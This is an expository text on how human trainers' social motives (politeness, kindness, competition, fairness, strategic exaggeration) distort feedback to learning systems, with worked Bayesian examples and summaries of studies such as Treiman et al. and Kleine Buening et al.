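The evidence that people are polite to machines is mixed, but a simple precaution is to have a person or device other than the system being judged ask for the score. This should remove some of the politeness effect if there is one, and does little harm otherwise. A designer may still let a robot collect its own ratings when a second device would be expensive and the scores don't have to be exact.

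The third party has to seem independent. Moving ratings to a separate screen may make no difference if the screen carries the chatbot's name or users believe the chatbot receives their answers. A plain form is also less likely to inflate ratings than a friendly chatbot. In four marketing studies, people rated products higher when a chatbot collected their reviews than when they filled in a form, even though they were not reviewing the chatbot. The increase came mainly from enjoying the conversation when the chatbot was moderately human-like, but the feeling that someone was present mattered more when it was very human-like. Interventions against both causes failed to remove the increase. Readers also found the chatbot-collected reviews less helpful, possibly because they were shorter.

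The third party should only ask for the rating, which should come from the person who used the system. *Online vs Offline* (2024) compared users' ratings of their own conversations with empathetic chatbots to ratings by outsiders who read the conversations. The outsiders agreed poorly with the users and with one another. An outsider has less reason to be polite but doesn't know what the user wanted or how the conversation felt.

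Developers with many users can measure politeness directly by randomly assigning users to be asked for the score by either the system or a neutral form. They would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. That is far more than any of the laboratory experiments had, but few for a popular app.

They should also make the comparison separately for good and bad performances. In the experiments by Nass and colleagues, everyone received the same lesson from a computer that praised itself, so the results can't show whether people are more polite about failures. That difference matters more to a learner than the average size of the effect, because extra generosity towards failures narrows the gap between the ratings of good and bad work, as it did among the students who rated their project groups with harmony in mind.

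### Competing through the learner

Trainers can also have social goals that involve other people more than the machine. For example, a trainer may want her learner to do better than her friends' learners. This is a form of self-presentation in which she tries to impress her friends through the learner's performance.

Li, Hung and colleagues (2014), in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, tested this with 85 people who trained a game-playing agent through Facebook. The agent learned to predict its trainer's feedback and chose the action with the highest predicted feedback. The researchers compared four versions of the training program. The first was the ordinary one, and the second also displayed the agent's past performance. The third added a leaderboard that ranked the agent against those of the trainer's Facebook friends and all other users. The fourth also sent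 the trainer notifications about the leaderboard.

People with a leaderboard trained for longer and gave more feedback, and their agents cleared more lines per game. Adding notifications raised the average training time further, but the median was lower than with the leaderboard alone, which suggests that a few very keen trainers account for the increase. The agents' performance did not improve further.

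Trainers who moved their mouse over the leaderboard more often also had better agents (r = 0.72 without notifications and 0.67 with them). This correlation is weaker evidence that the leaderboard helped than the comparison between versions is, because people whose agents are doing well may enjoy looking at the ranking. But the comparison doesn't show whether competition made each piece of feedback more accurate or whether the agents improved because they received more feedback.

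Competition helped the designer here because the leaderboard ranked agents by how well they played, so a trainer could not move up by giving her agent undeserved praise. A leaderboard that ranked household robots by their owners' scores would reward undeserved praise, and scores would probably inflate as public ratings did in the online marketplace. Ranking the robots by a camera's count of correctly placed forks and glasses instead would give owners a reason to score honestly, at least for the parts of the job the camera can count.

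## Trainers who want to change how the agent will treat others

A leaderboard gives a trainer a reason to care how well her learner performs, but she may also care how it will treat people after training. The owner whose robot pushed a child aside lowered its score for a faultless table from 5 to 1 because she thought the lower score would improve its behaviour.

A trainer can only do this if she knows or suspects that her responses are training data. If she does, the benefit to her of giving a response *f* has two parts:

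U(f) = v(f) + λ · G(π_f).

The first part, v(f), is the immediate value of the response to her. The policy π_f is the one the learner will have after learning from the response, G is how much good she expects that policy to do for the people it deals with, and λ is the goal weight she puts on them. Feedback has its social effects here by changing the policy, rather than by changing what the recipient believes as in the model of polite speech, so a trainer can pursue this goal even with a learner that has no feelings and no opinion of her.

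Trainers may also want an agent to treat others badly. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to post racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft had to shut the account down within 16 hours. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, cite the case as a reason to study what people do when they know an AI system is learning from them. Their own participants gave up reward to teach an AI fairness.

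### Refusing money to teach fairness

The researchers used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, both are paid accordingly; if not, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total.

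A trainer's choice to accept or refuse an offer isn't a rating, but it works as evaluative feedback for an AI proposer that learns from it. The proposer learns from a refusal that the offer was bad, but not what would be better. Unlike giving a low score in an app, refusing also costs the trainer money.

In the first experiment, 213 people played 24 rounds as responders, half with an AI proposer and half with a human proposer. Each offer was between $1 and $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted $3 or less as unfair. They told 110 of the participants that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. During the game, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI was learning. The other 103 were not told about any training.

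The trainers refused more unfair offers than the control group did (p = 0.01). They could have done this to earn more later. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, and the rate would rise to 15% in the later session. Refusing every unfair offer would therefore cost them about five cents on average, while an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 could earn them an extra 45 cents in a single round.

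The second experiment added a group whose AI would face only other people. The paper plots acceptance rates but doesn't give the numbers, so the last column of this table gives the size of each difference, calculated from the test statistics.

| Who would face the trained AI | Trainers | Control group | Extra refusals of unfair offers, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trainer (first experiment) | 110 | 103 | 0.4 |
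| The trainer (second experiment) | 127 | 101 | 0.6 |
| Only other people (second experiment) | 107 | 101 | 0.7 |

People who trained an AI for strangers gave up as much money as people who trained one for themselves. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about 0.3 standard deviations between the two groups. Both groups also accepted fewer fair offers than the control group, apparently because they refused more offers of $4, which had not happened in the first experiment.

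Treiman and colleagues conclude that people want AI to be fair even when they won't benefit, but they also discuss other explanations. Someone who trains an AI for strangers may hope that strangers are doing the same for her. The stakes were tiny, and people might be less principled if fairness cost them a week's wages. The researchers also didn't tell the trainers how the AI would learn. If it learned to maximise its own income, refusals would teach it to make better offers, but if it learned to minimise the responder's income, every refusal would count as a success. The trainers seem to have guessed that refusals would teach it fairness.

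### Whether trainers think about the future

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments of this kind, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, according to Washington University in St. Louis. People again changed their choices to favour fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit from the training.

Concern for the future does not easily explain the results of one variation. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, describes a version in which the trainers learned that nobody in the study would ever meet their AI. In the formula above, G should then be close to zero, since the policy will not affect anyone, and the extra refusals should disappear. Instead, the results were very similar to the original ones. Kool told Washington University in St. Louis that participants "may not really be thinking about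 the future consequences" and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives. The trainers may also have felt watched because of the webcam picture and wanted to look principled, which would be a case of presentational utility.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated fairness from self-interest by having participants train the AI as a responder instead of a proposer. Some participants learned that they would later make offers to the AI they were training. Suppose such a trainer is offered $2 out of $10. If she accepts, she earns $2 and teaches the AI to accept low offers, so she can later offer it $2 and keep $8. If she refuses, she earns nothing and teaches the AI to refuse $2 as well. Accepting earns her more both now and later, yet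 in three experiments people rejected unfair offers.

The researchers take this as a sign that trainers rely more on intuition than on deliberation. It is good evidence that the trainers were not calculating their own gain, but weaker evidence that they didn't deliberate, because someone who deliberates may still decide that an AI should stand up for itself or for whoever it will represent.

In the 2024 study, the researchers also invited people to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Former trainers kept up their new behaviour, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as habit. A trainer who had refused offers only to improve the AI would have had no reason to continue. Some may have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. In either case, a designer can't restore people's ordinary behaviour by removing the training notice.

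A notice about AI training may have little effect on people who don't read it. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), participants could agree to AI training and then choose whether to read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most agreed, and most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who had never heard of the training, while those who read it refused more unfair offers. In a second experiment, brief and detailed information led to similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour.

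Treiman and colleagues conclude that disclosure changes the data only when people engage with the disclosure. But people chose whether to read it, and those who care about fairness may be more likely to do so. Under either explanation, a system trained on everyone's choices gets a mixture of readers' and non-readers' behavior. If, hypothetically, readers refuse 70% of unfair offers, non-readers refuse 50%, and one person in five reads, the combined refusal rate is 54%, which is not the rate of either group.

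### When an algorithm decides for later participants

In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) found less concern for strangers. In each of 30 rounds of a dictator game, 161 trainers chose between two ways of dividing points with a partner, who had no say. The selfish option never gave the trainer fewer points than the alternative, and it often gave the partner fewer. The trainer and partner had both earned their points by doing the same tedious task.

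An algorithm then learned from the trainer's 30 choices and made a 31st on her behalf, and that choice determined real payments. Every trainer knew this in advance. The five groups differed in whom the algorithm would affect and in what the trainer could gain or lose. The last column covers only the rounds in which one option was better for the trainer and the other for her partner.

| What the algorithm's choice determined | Selfish choices, all rounds | Selfish choices, conflicting interests |
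|---|---|---|
| Payments to the current pair only | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| Also payments to a later pair | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| The same, and the trainer gets half of what the later dictator earns | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, but with a 50% chance that she gets half of what the later partner earns instead | 58.7% | 48.4% |
| Payments to the current pair only, with a 50% chance that the two payments are swapped | 63.9% | 58.2% |

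Telling trainers that their choices would affect a later pair made no detectable difference. Trainers were much less selfish when they might share the outcome of the later partner instead of the later dictator (58.7% against 73.0%, p < 0.001). Klockmann and colleagues compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose a society's rules without knowing what position they will hold in it.

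Part of the change is ordinary self-interest, because a trainer who might receive the partner's share has a reason to make that share larger. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a formula for the trainer's utility,

u = (1 − w) · (own payoff) + w · (partner's payoff),

where *w* is the goal weight on the partner. If trainers had cared only about their own expected earnings, the risk of ending up with the partner's share would have raised *w* by 0.1. In fact it was higher by 0.16 when the trainer was ahead of her partner (0.34 to 0.51) and by 0.29 when she was behind (−0.04 to 0.25). So the risk seems to have made trainers more considerate than their own interests required.

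The last two rows of the table compare trainers with and without a later pair when their own role is uncertain. A trainer who maximised her expected earnings would choose the selfish option in 80% of rounds with a later pair and 70% without one. Actual trainers chose it less often with a later pair (58.7%, compared with 63.9% without one). The evidence for this difference (p = 0.08 over all rounds and 0.04 where interests conflicted) is weaker than for the difference between sharing with the later dictator and facing an uncertain role, and it weakened further when the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

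These results seem to conflict with the ultimatum experiments, where people gave up money to train an AI for strangers. One reason may be that Klockmann and colleagues had no group whose choices didn't train an algorithm. Even their baseline trainers knew an algorithm was learning from them, so any effect of that knowledge would be present in every row. The groups were also small, with 30 to 34 trainers each, and the comparison between the first two rows is compatible with anything from a 7-point fall in selfish choices to a 9-point rise. The games also differ, because a responder who refuses $2 is punishing someone else's unfairness, while a dictator has to give up her own advantage. People may be more willing to teach a machine fairness in the first situation.

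### Raters who exaggerate

In these experiments, a trainer had no reason to worry about what other trainers were telling the same AI. A household robot may have several owners, and a chatbot has many raters. These trainers will disagree about how the agent should treat people, so each has a reason to exaggerate their feedback to offset the others'.

Suppose three people share a robot and each rates, from 1 to 10, how cautious it should be around guests. Their honest ratings are 4, 5 and 6, and the robot adopts the average, 5. The last rater wants 6. If she reports 10 instead, the average becomes (4 + 5 + 10) / 3 = 6.33, which is only a third of a point from what she wants instead of a full point. (Reporting 9 would give her exactly 6.)

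If the robot adopts the median (the middle rating), its setting stays at 5 whether she reports 6 or 10. She could change the result only by reporting less than 5, which would move it away from what she wants. Similarly, the rater who wants 4 could change it only by reporting more than 5, and the one who wants 5 already has it. So each does best by being honest, as long as each has one ideal setting and prefers results closer to it.

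If the robot uses the average and everyone exaggerates, it can still behave just as it would have if everyone had been honest. Suppose the first rater reports 1 and the last reports 10. The middle one then has to report 4 to bring the average to the 5 she wants. None of the three ratings is true, so a designer who used them to learn what each owner wants would be wrong about all three.

The median offers no protection if two of the three raters exaggerate in the same direction, or if all of them add a point out of kindness. It also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. With honest ratings of 4, 5 and 9, the average is 6 but the median is 5, even if the third person wants a 9 because she has a fragile grandmother.

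### What strategyproofness costs

Real policies have many features, and trainers often report preferences between pairs of behaviours instead of naming an ideal setting. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their model, each of *k* trainers values a behaviour as a weighted sum of its known features, using her own weights. She compares pairs of behaviours with the usual Boltzmann noise, but may answer as if her weights were different. A method is strategyproof if no trainer can expect to get a policy she likes better by answering this way, whatever the others report. The designer wants the policy that is best for the trainers on average.

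A small example shows how a trainer can benefit from lying. The household is invented, but the scores come from the paper. Maya cares only about how fast the robot lays the table, and Tom cares only about how neat the result is. Careful laying scores 0.5 on speed and 0.5 on neatness, while rushed laying scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on neatness.

| | Worth to Maya | Worth to Tom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
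| Careful, Maya honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rushed, Maya honest | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Careful, Maya pretends to dislike neatness | 0 (as reported) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Rushed, Maya pretends to dislike neatness | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |

If Maya is honest, the robot lays the table carefully. If she answers as though she dislikes neatness, which she doesn't actually care about, as much as she likes speed, the robot rushes. Maya then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and Tom gets nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar trick to prove that a single dishonest trainer can, in the worst case, make the policy chosen by one existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

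They then prove that complete protection can greatly reduce the trainers' average benefit. They translate each training problem into an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. The favoured voter may want something useless to everyone else, and the two options may be useless to everybody. In the worst case, therefore, a strategyproof method with k trainers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, however much data it collects.

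To do better, the researchers use a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each trainer's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then calculates the lowest benefit each policy could have within those margins and picks the policy for which this is highest.

The proof requires that the learner can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Maya's lie worked because the robot could work faster only by being less neat. If it could set speed and neatness independently, pretending to dislike neatness would change only the neatness, which she doesn't care about.

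Under this assumption, the most a trainer can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons each trainer makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves this limit. The comparisons also have to cover the whole range of possible policies, not just the good ones, because a trainer who lies might steer the learner toward any of them.

The policy's shortfall from the best possible average benefit is at most of the order of

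√(d/k) + k · √(d/n),

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term is the cost of using medians instead of averages, and it falls as trainers join. It can only do so if the median settles near the average, which it won't if most people care a little about a feature and a few care a great deal. The second term comes from errors in estimating the weights, and it grows with the number of trainers. If a designer doubles the number of trainers and wants to keep this term the same, each of them must make four times as many comparisons, which is eight times as many in total. The guarantee includes this factor of *k* even when all the trainers want the same thing and nobody has a reason to lie.

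All of this assumes that people's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and Kleine Buening and colleagues leave other kinds of preference to future work. They also describe methods that pay trainers for honesty, which they think are often impractical, and a method by Hao and Duan that gradually gives more weight to trainers who prove accurate.

The theory puts a limit on what a skilled manipulator can gain, but it does not predict how many trainers will try. The people who trained an AI responder in 2025 passed up an easy way to profit from their influence, so a designer who accepts all the drawbacks of protection may be guarding against something few raters do. Still, a few manipulative trainers can be enough to cause harm, as the users who trained Tay showed.

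### Bias or information

Treiman and colleagues regard the shift in people's choices as a problem for AI systems meant to learn unbiased representations of human preferences. Whether the shift is a bias depends on what the designer wants the system to learn. Suppose a company wants to predict which pay offers job applicants will accept. If its training data come from people who knew they were teaching an AI, the system will predict too many refusals.

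The same shift may be useful for an AI that makes offers to people. An AI that maximised its own share could learn from control-group data to offer people $2 out of $10, because many of them put up with it. By refusing more often, the trainers express a judgement about how such an AI ought to behave. Klockmann and colleagues similarly argue that most people are not ideal models of ethical conduct, so designers should consider giving machines explicit ethical rules instead of simply aggregating what people do.

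It is unclear from the evidence how much thought people put into these judgements. In the 2026 study, only people who read the information changed their choices, which suggests some thought, but the change persisted after training, which suggests habit. People's standards can also be mistaken, or vary from person to person. For example, people broadly agree on how to split $10 fairly, but not on who should get the next donated kidney.

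Exaggeration is easier to classify, because the rater misreports even her own standards. The rater who reported 10 wanted a 6, and would have said 6 if she were the robot's only trainer. But someone who refuses $3 because she thinks no AI should offer it would still refuse if she were training the AI alone. A designer could test for exaggeration by telling some raters that the agent will learn only from them and checking whether their scores become less extreme.

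Designers can also make responses less ambiguous by asking trainers separately whether they would accept an offer and whether an AI should make it, and by recording what each trainer had read about the training. The owner whose robot pushed the child aside also needs two scores, one for the table and one for how the robot treated people. She can then give the table a 5 and the treatment a 1 without suggesting that the robot put the forks in the wrong place.

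## Inferring the trainer's motive and the task value together

A robot has little to infer when its owner scores the table it set and its manners separately, but most trainers give a single score. The learner then has to infer how much of the score reflects the quality of the work and how much reflects the trainer's social goals. It can infer both together because each is evidence about the other. For example, a trainer who praises a table set without forks is probably being kind, so the robot should give less weight to her praise for the next table.

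### Two unknowns and one piece of feedback

Let *v* be the task value, simplified here to good or bad, and let *g* be the trainer's motive. A learner that receives feedback *f* can apply Bayes' rule to both:

P(v, g | f) ∝ P(f | v, g) · P(v) · P(g).

P(v) and P(g) are what the learner believed about the work and the trainer beforehand. P(f | v, g) is how likely a trainer with that motive is to give this feedback to work of that quality. (The suspicious learner in the model of polite speech does the same with words.)

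Suppose half of all work is good, half of all trainers are candid, and the other half are kind. The table gives invented probabilities that each type of trainer will praise a piece of work. For simplicity, trainers always either praise or criticise the work.

| | Candid trainer | Kind trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Bad work | 0.10 | 0.80 |

All four combinations start out equally likely, so the learner only has to add up the entries. After praise,

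P(good | praise) = (0.90 + 0.95) / (0.90 + 0.95 + 0.10 + 0.80) = 0.67.

A trusting learner, one that assumes every trainer is candid, would have put the probability at 0.90. Criticism is more convincing because most of it comes from candid trainers. It raises the probability that the work is bad to 1.10 / 1.25 = 0.88, close to the trusting learner's 0.90.

The learner can use the same calculations to infer the trainer's motive. After praise, there is a 64% chance that she is kind, and after criticism, an 80% chance that she is candid.

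The formula's prior, P(v) · P(g), treats quality and motive as independent. If trainers become kind mainly when a learner is struggling, the learner has to replace it with a joint prior, P(v, g).

### One table the robot knows is bad

The learner can find out much more about the trainer if she judges something whose quality it already knows. Suppose the robot knowingly lays a table badly. A kind trainer is eight times as likely as a candid one to praise the result.

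| Her response to known bad work | Chance that she is kind | Chance that work she praises later is good |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Praises one bad item | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Criticises one bad item | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Praises three bad items | 0.998 | 0.54 |
| Criticises three bad items | 0.01 | 0.89 |

The robot learns almost nothing about the trainer's motive from a test item it already knows is good. Both kinds of trainer usually praise good work, so praise for it raises the chance that she is kind from 50% to only 51%, and the value of her later praise stays at 0.67.

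Test items are useful only if the trainer evaluates them as she would the robot's other work. A trainer who gives kind feedback because the robot seems to be struggling may give frank feedback on a table that she recognises as a test.

### What scores alone cannot show

Without test items, a generous trainer and good work can produce the same scores. Suppose a trainer praises 86% of a robot's tables, and the robot doesn't know how many are good. If she is candid, 95% of the tables must be good, but if she is kind, only 40% are. Both explanations predict praise for 86% of tables in no particular order, so another thousand scores would not favour either one.

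A praise rate well below 80% would rule out the kind trainer only because the example specifies how often she praises bad work, which a real learner would also have to estimate.

Numerical scores have the same problem. If each score is the task value plus a constant amount of generosity, an average score of 4 could mean that the tables are worth 4 and the trainer is honest, or that they are worth 3 and she adds a point. The learner can infer only the differences in value between tables, and only if she is equally generous to all of them.

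Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into behaviour. Any reward function can produce any behaviour, given the right planner. For example, a trainer who likes neat tables and scores them sincerely gives the same scores as one who likes messy tables and reports the opposite of what she thinks. A learner that picks one of these explanations and acts on it can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible choice.

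Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help, because reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, since the length of a description depends on the programming language. They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which it can't get from observation alone. A test item depends on such an assumption, because someone other than the trainer has to decide that the table is bad.

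### Telling generosity from good work

Test items are the most direct solution, but other kinds of information also help.

A second trainer can help separate the trainer's motive from the task value. If two trainers from the example independently praise the same work, the probability that it is good rises from 0.67 to 0.81. If one trainer judges it twice and praises it both times, the probability rises only to 0.72, because a kind trainer is likely to be kind both times. With numerical scores, comparing several trainers who judge the same tables shows which of them are more generous, but not how generous they all are. A habit that everyone shares, such as giving five stars in an online marketplace, therefore goes undetected.

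A designer can also ask the same trainer to judge the same work with different goals. If she gives a table a 2 when asked to be accurate and a 4 when asked to be encouraging, the difference can't be due to the table. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses this method on language models acting as trainers. The researchers tell the model how many stars a cake deserves, instruct it either to be informative or to make the baker feel good, and ask it to choose what to say. Because they set both the quality and the goal, they can study how the model trades one aim against another. A person's goals are harder to control. In the experiment on polite speech, self-presentation had the largest weight even when Ann's goal was accuracy.

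Finally, the learner can rely on what it knows about trainers in general. In the example, the probability of "good" after praise is 0.84 if 90% of trainers are candid and 0.56 if only 10% are. The learner has to get this prior from another source, such as test items given to many earlier trainers. If it guesses the prior, its answer will depend heavily on the guess.

### Choosing a punishment with an audience in mind

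People make similar inferences about those who punish. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, begin with a punisher who ignores her reputation. The value to her of an action *a* is

U(a) = ω_self · U_self(a) + ω_social · U_social(a) + ω_target · U_target(a).

The three utilities are the consequences for the punisher herself, for society and for the person she punishes, and each ω is the weight she gives that goal. An audience that sees her choice can use Bayes' rule to infer the weights. A punisher who cares about her reputation anticipates this inference, so the model adds a fourth term, ω_reputation · P(impression | a), where P(impression | a) is the probability that action a gives the audience the impression she wants.

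This can make a reward for punishing counterproductive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all people are selfish. Without payment, 10% of selfish people and 60% of unselfish people would punish a cheat, so an audience would think a punisher had a 14% chance of being selfish. If a small payment raises those rates to 60% and 65%, the chance rises to 48%. Someone who wants to look unselfish may then prefer not to punish.

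The researchers compared the model with experiments from three published papers. In one, people were less willing to punish for a small payment than for none, but their willingness recovered when the payment was very large. In another, people could spend up to 45 of their 50 cents to punish someone who had divided money unfairly. They punished more often and more harshly when a future partner was watching. In the third, people punished less if they had first had a chance to show they were unselfish by helping someone.

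The model reproduces these patterns, but Radkani and colleagues chose its parameters by hand instead of fitting them systematically. Its most distinctive prediction is that people who want to look unselfish will sometimes punish more when punishing costs them more. An experiment that varied only the cost of punishing would test this, but the researchers found none.

### What observers learn from a punishment

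The 2025 study by Radkani and colleagues examines how observers interpret a punishment. Its three main experiments were preregistered and had 1,254 participants in total (358, 535 and 361). Participants read about imaginary societies in which an authority catches someone doing something unfamiliar. In one story, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". The invented words kept participants from relying on existing opinions.

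Participants rated how wrong the act was and how just, biased and selfish the authority was. They gave these ratings before learning the authority's choice, and again for each of the three possible choices. The researchers varied what participants knew beforehand.

The model has the same structure as the formula at the start of this section. Wrongness takes the place of task value, and the motive consists of the weights the authority gives to its own gain, the effect on the person punished, and justice. The utility of justice is highest when the punishment is proportional to the wrong. This connects the two inferences, because a harsh punishment from a just authority implies a serious offence.

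In the first experiment, participants who knew only that the authority cared about justice judged the act about 1.3 points more wrong on a seven-point scale if the authority punished it than if the authority did nothing. When they had read that the authority didn't particularly care about justice, the difference was about 0.6 points smaller. When they already knew the act was wrong, they learned about the authority instead, and judged an authority who punished it 2.2 points more just than one who did nothing. When they knew the act was harmless, punishing it made the authority seem about 1.5 points less just.

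In an earlier experiment by Radkani and colleagues with 100 people, participants more often said they didn't know how wrong an act was when the authority punishing it was not motivated by justice. They treated the punishment as uninformative, and a learner should treat praise from someone who praises everything the same way.

In the second main experiment, the authority was sometimes an ally or a competitor of the person punished. Participants learned more about the act when an ally punished it or a competitor did not, although one of the two tests of this effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). But unexpected feedback isn't always more informative. In the example with candid and kind trainers, criticism from a trainer known to be kind gives a probability of only 0.80 that the work is bad, compared with 0.90 for a candid trainer, because the kind trainer mistakenly criticises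 5% of good work. If she did so for only 1%, the probability would be 0.95.

The third experiment varied whether the authority gained or lost by punishing. As expected, participants saw authorities who acted against their own interests as less selfish.

The researchers set the model's parameters using the first experiment and then predicted how beliefs would change in the other two. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual changes and compares the model with the better of two simple rules. One rule used only the harm to the person punished, and the other also used the authority's own gain or loss.

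| Belief about | Joint inference | Better simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong the act was | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| The authority's concern for justice | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| The authority's bias | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| The authority's selfishness | 0.65 | 0.49 |

This is strong support for joint inference, because the model had to predict new people's answers in new situations. It did miss some effects, such as participants' general tendency to see unjust choices as more selfish. The correlations also concern group averages, so they don't show that each person reasons this way. The participants were American adults who reported beliefs about imaginary people, and none of them received the punishment.

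### How the same feedback drives people apart

People who interpret feedback in light of their existing beliefs may still disagree after seeing the same feedback. Suppose two pupils watch a trainer criticise four essays that contain slang. One pupil is 95% sure that slang is fine, and the other is 95% sure that it is bad. Both think the trainer is equally likely to be fair or harsh. A fair trainer criticises good essays 10% of the time and a harsh trainer 80%, while either kind criticises bad essays 90% of the time.

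| | First pupil, before | First pupil, after | Second pupil, before | Second pupil, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slang is fine | 95% | 86% | 5% | 2% |
| The trainer is fair | 50% | 7% | 50% | 49% |

They still disagree about slang, and now they also disagree about the trainer. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

Radkani and colleagues tested this in a fourth experiment, in which 165 people saw an authority harshly punish the same act four days in a row. One group believed beforehand that the act was wrong. A second group was unsure about the act but believed the authority was just. A third group believed the act was harmless. By the end, the first two groups largely agreed, but the third group's average rating of the act's wrongness was still 2.0 points from the first group's. The first and third groups had started with no information about the authority's motives, but they now differed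 by 1.7 points on how just it was.

Punishment never led participants to judge the act more favorably, but it may do so outside the laboratory. The researchers cite a study from the early 2000s in which young adults who had never shared music files judged file sharing less ethical when the penalties were more severe, while those who had shared files judged it more ethical.

Existing attitudes can have a similar effect. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism started out with more faith in the authority's justice and judged the act more wrong. In simulations, the model predicts that these differences would persist or grow if people saw more punishments.

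In MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), Saxe suggests that authorities should make a punishment look proportional and motivated by care for the punished person's future, though she warns that this may fail if people already believe otherwise. *A computational model of strategic punishment in divided societies* simulates authorities who choose punishments with a divided audience in mind. Some want to teach a norm and others to protect their reputation, and these aims often conflict.

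### Children and the trainer who praises everything

Even young children can judge a trainer by the trainer's feedback on work of known quality. In *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise* (Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues, 2018), 40 children aged four and five watched two videos, each showing a trainer judging a boy's tracings of shapes. In each video, three of the six tracings were clearly good and three clearly bad. One trainer praised only the good ones, and the other praised all six.

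The children had made two tracings of their own, which the experimenter had put away in envelopes. She told them that each trainer had praised one of the two, and asked which was better. Of the 40 children, 72.5% chose the tracing that the selective trainer had praised. Another 40 children were asked which trainer was trying to be nice, and 82.5% chose the one who praised everything. Among 86 adults, the figures were 87.2% and 93.0%.

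Because the children might have trusted the trainer who praised less often, a second experiment had both trainers praise three tracings, but one praised the bad ones. Of 24 four-year-olds, 75% still chose the tracing praised by the trainer whose judgements matched the quality of the work.

In the earlier example, six tracings would be enough to tell the candid trainer from the kind one. Later praise would make the probability of "good" 0.89 if it came from the candid trainer and 0.54 if it came from the kind one.

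Real praise is harder to interpret because children rarely see a trainer judge six pieces of work whose quality is obvious. They also tend to overestimate their own abilities, so they may be less critical of praise for their own work than of praise for another child's. *Association Between Children’s Theory of Mind and Responses to Insincere Praise* offers some support for this, based on 52 young children's responses to stories about insincere praise after a failure. The children rated their performance higher than when they received no feedback, but their motivation was lower. Of them, 27 thought the trainer had praised the result and 18 thought she had praised their effort.

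Children may also draw conclusions the trainer did not intend. In *You did incredibly well!*, 76% of children thought a student who received inflated praise was less smart than one who received none, and 73% thought the praised student had worked harder. This finding resembles the praise/criticism paradox described earlier.

### When a candid trainer is mistaken for a kind one

A learner that misjudges the trainer's motive can do worse than one that ignores it. Suppose the trainers are the same as in the earlier example and 40% of a robot's tables are good. After each piece of feedback, the robot decides whether the table was more likely good or bad.

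| What the robot assumes | Correct if she is candid | Correct if she is kind |
|---|---|---|
| She is candid | 90% | 50% |
| She is kind | 60% | 60% |
| Either is equally likely, and it first tests her with one bad table | 87% | 58% |

If the robot wrongly assumes that a candid trainer is kind, it gives a table she praises only a 44% chance of being good. It then calls every table bad and is right 60% of the time, the same as if it ignored her. Trusting her would have made it right 90% of the time. Wrongly assuming that a kind trainer is candid lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points here instead of 30, although this mistake would be worse if acting on a bad table were dangerous. With a single test item, the robot comes close to the best result with either trainer.

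A learner can make this mistake if it underestimates its own work. Suppose 95% of the robot's tables are good, but it estimates that only 40% are. A candid trainer praises nine of the first ten. That is far more praise than the robot expects from a candid trainer, so it becomes more than 99% sure that she is kind. It then ignores her praise, judges its tables bad, and is correct for only 5% of them. A robot that started with the same estimate but took her praise at face value would judge 90% correctly.

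Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study a similar risk with demonstrations. Suppose a robot is learning whether people may walk on the grass, and sees someone take the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a person who is only walking takes either route, but a person teaching the robot walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. A robot that assumes she is teaching therefore concludes that the grass is forbidden. If she was only walking, the chance that it's forbidden is just two in three.

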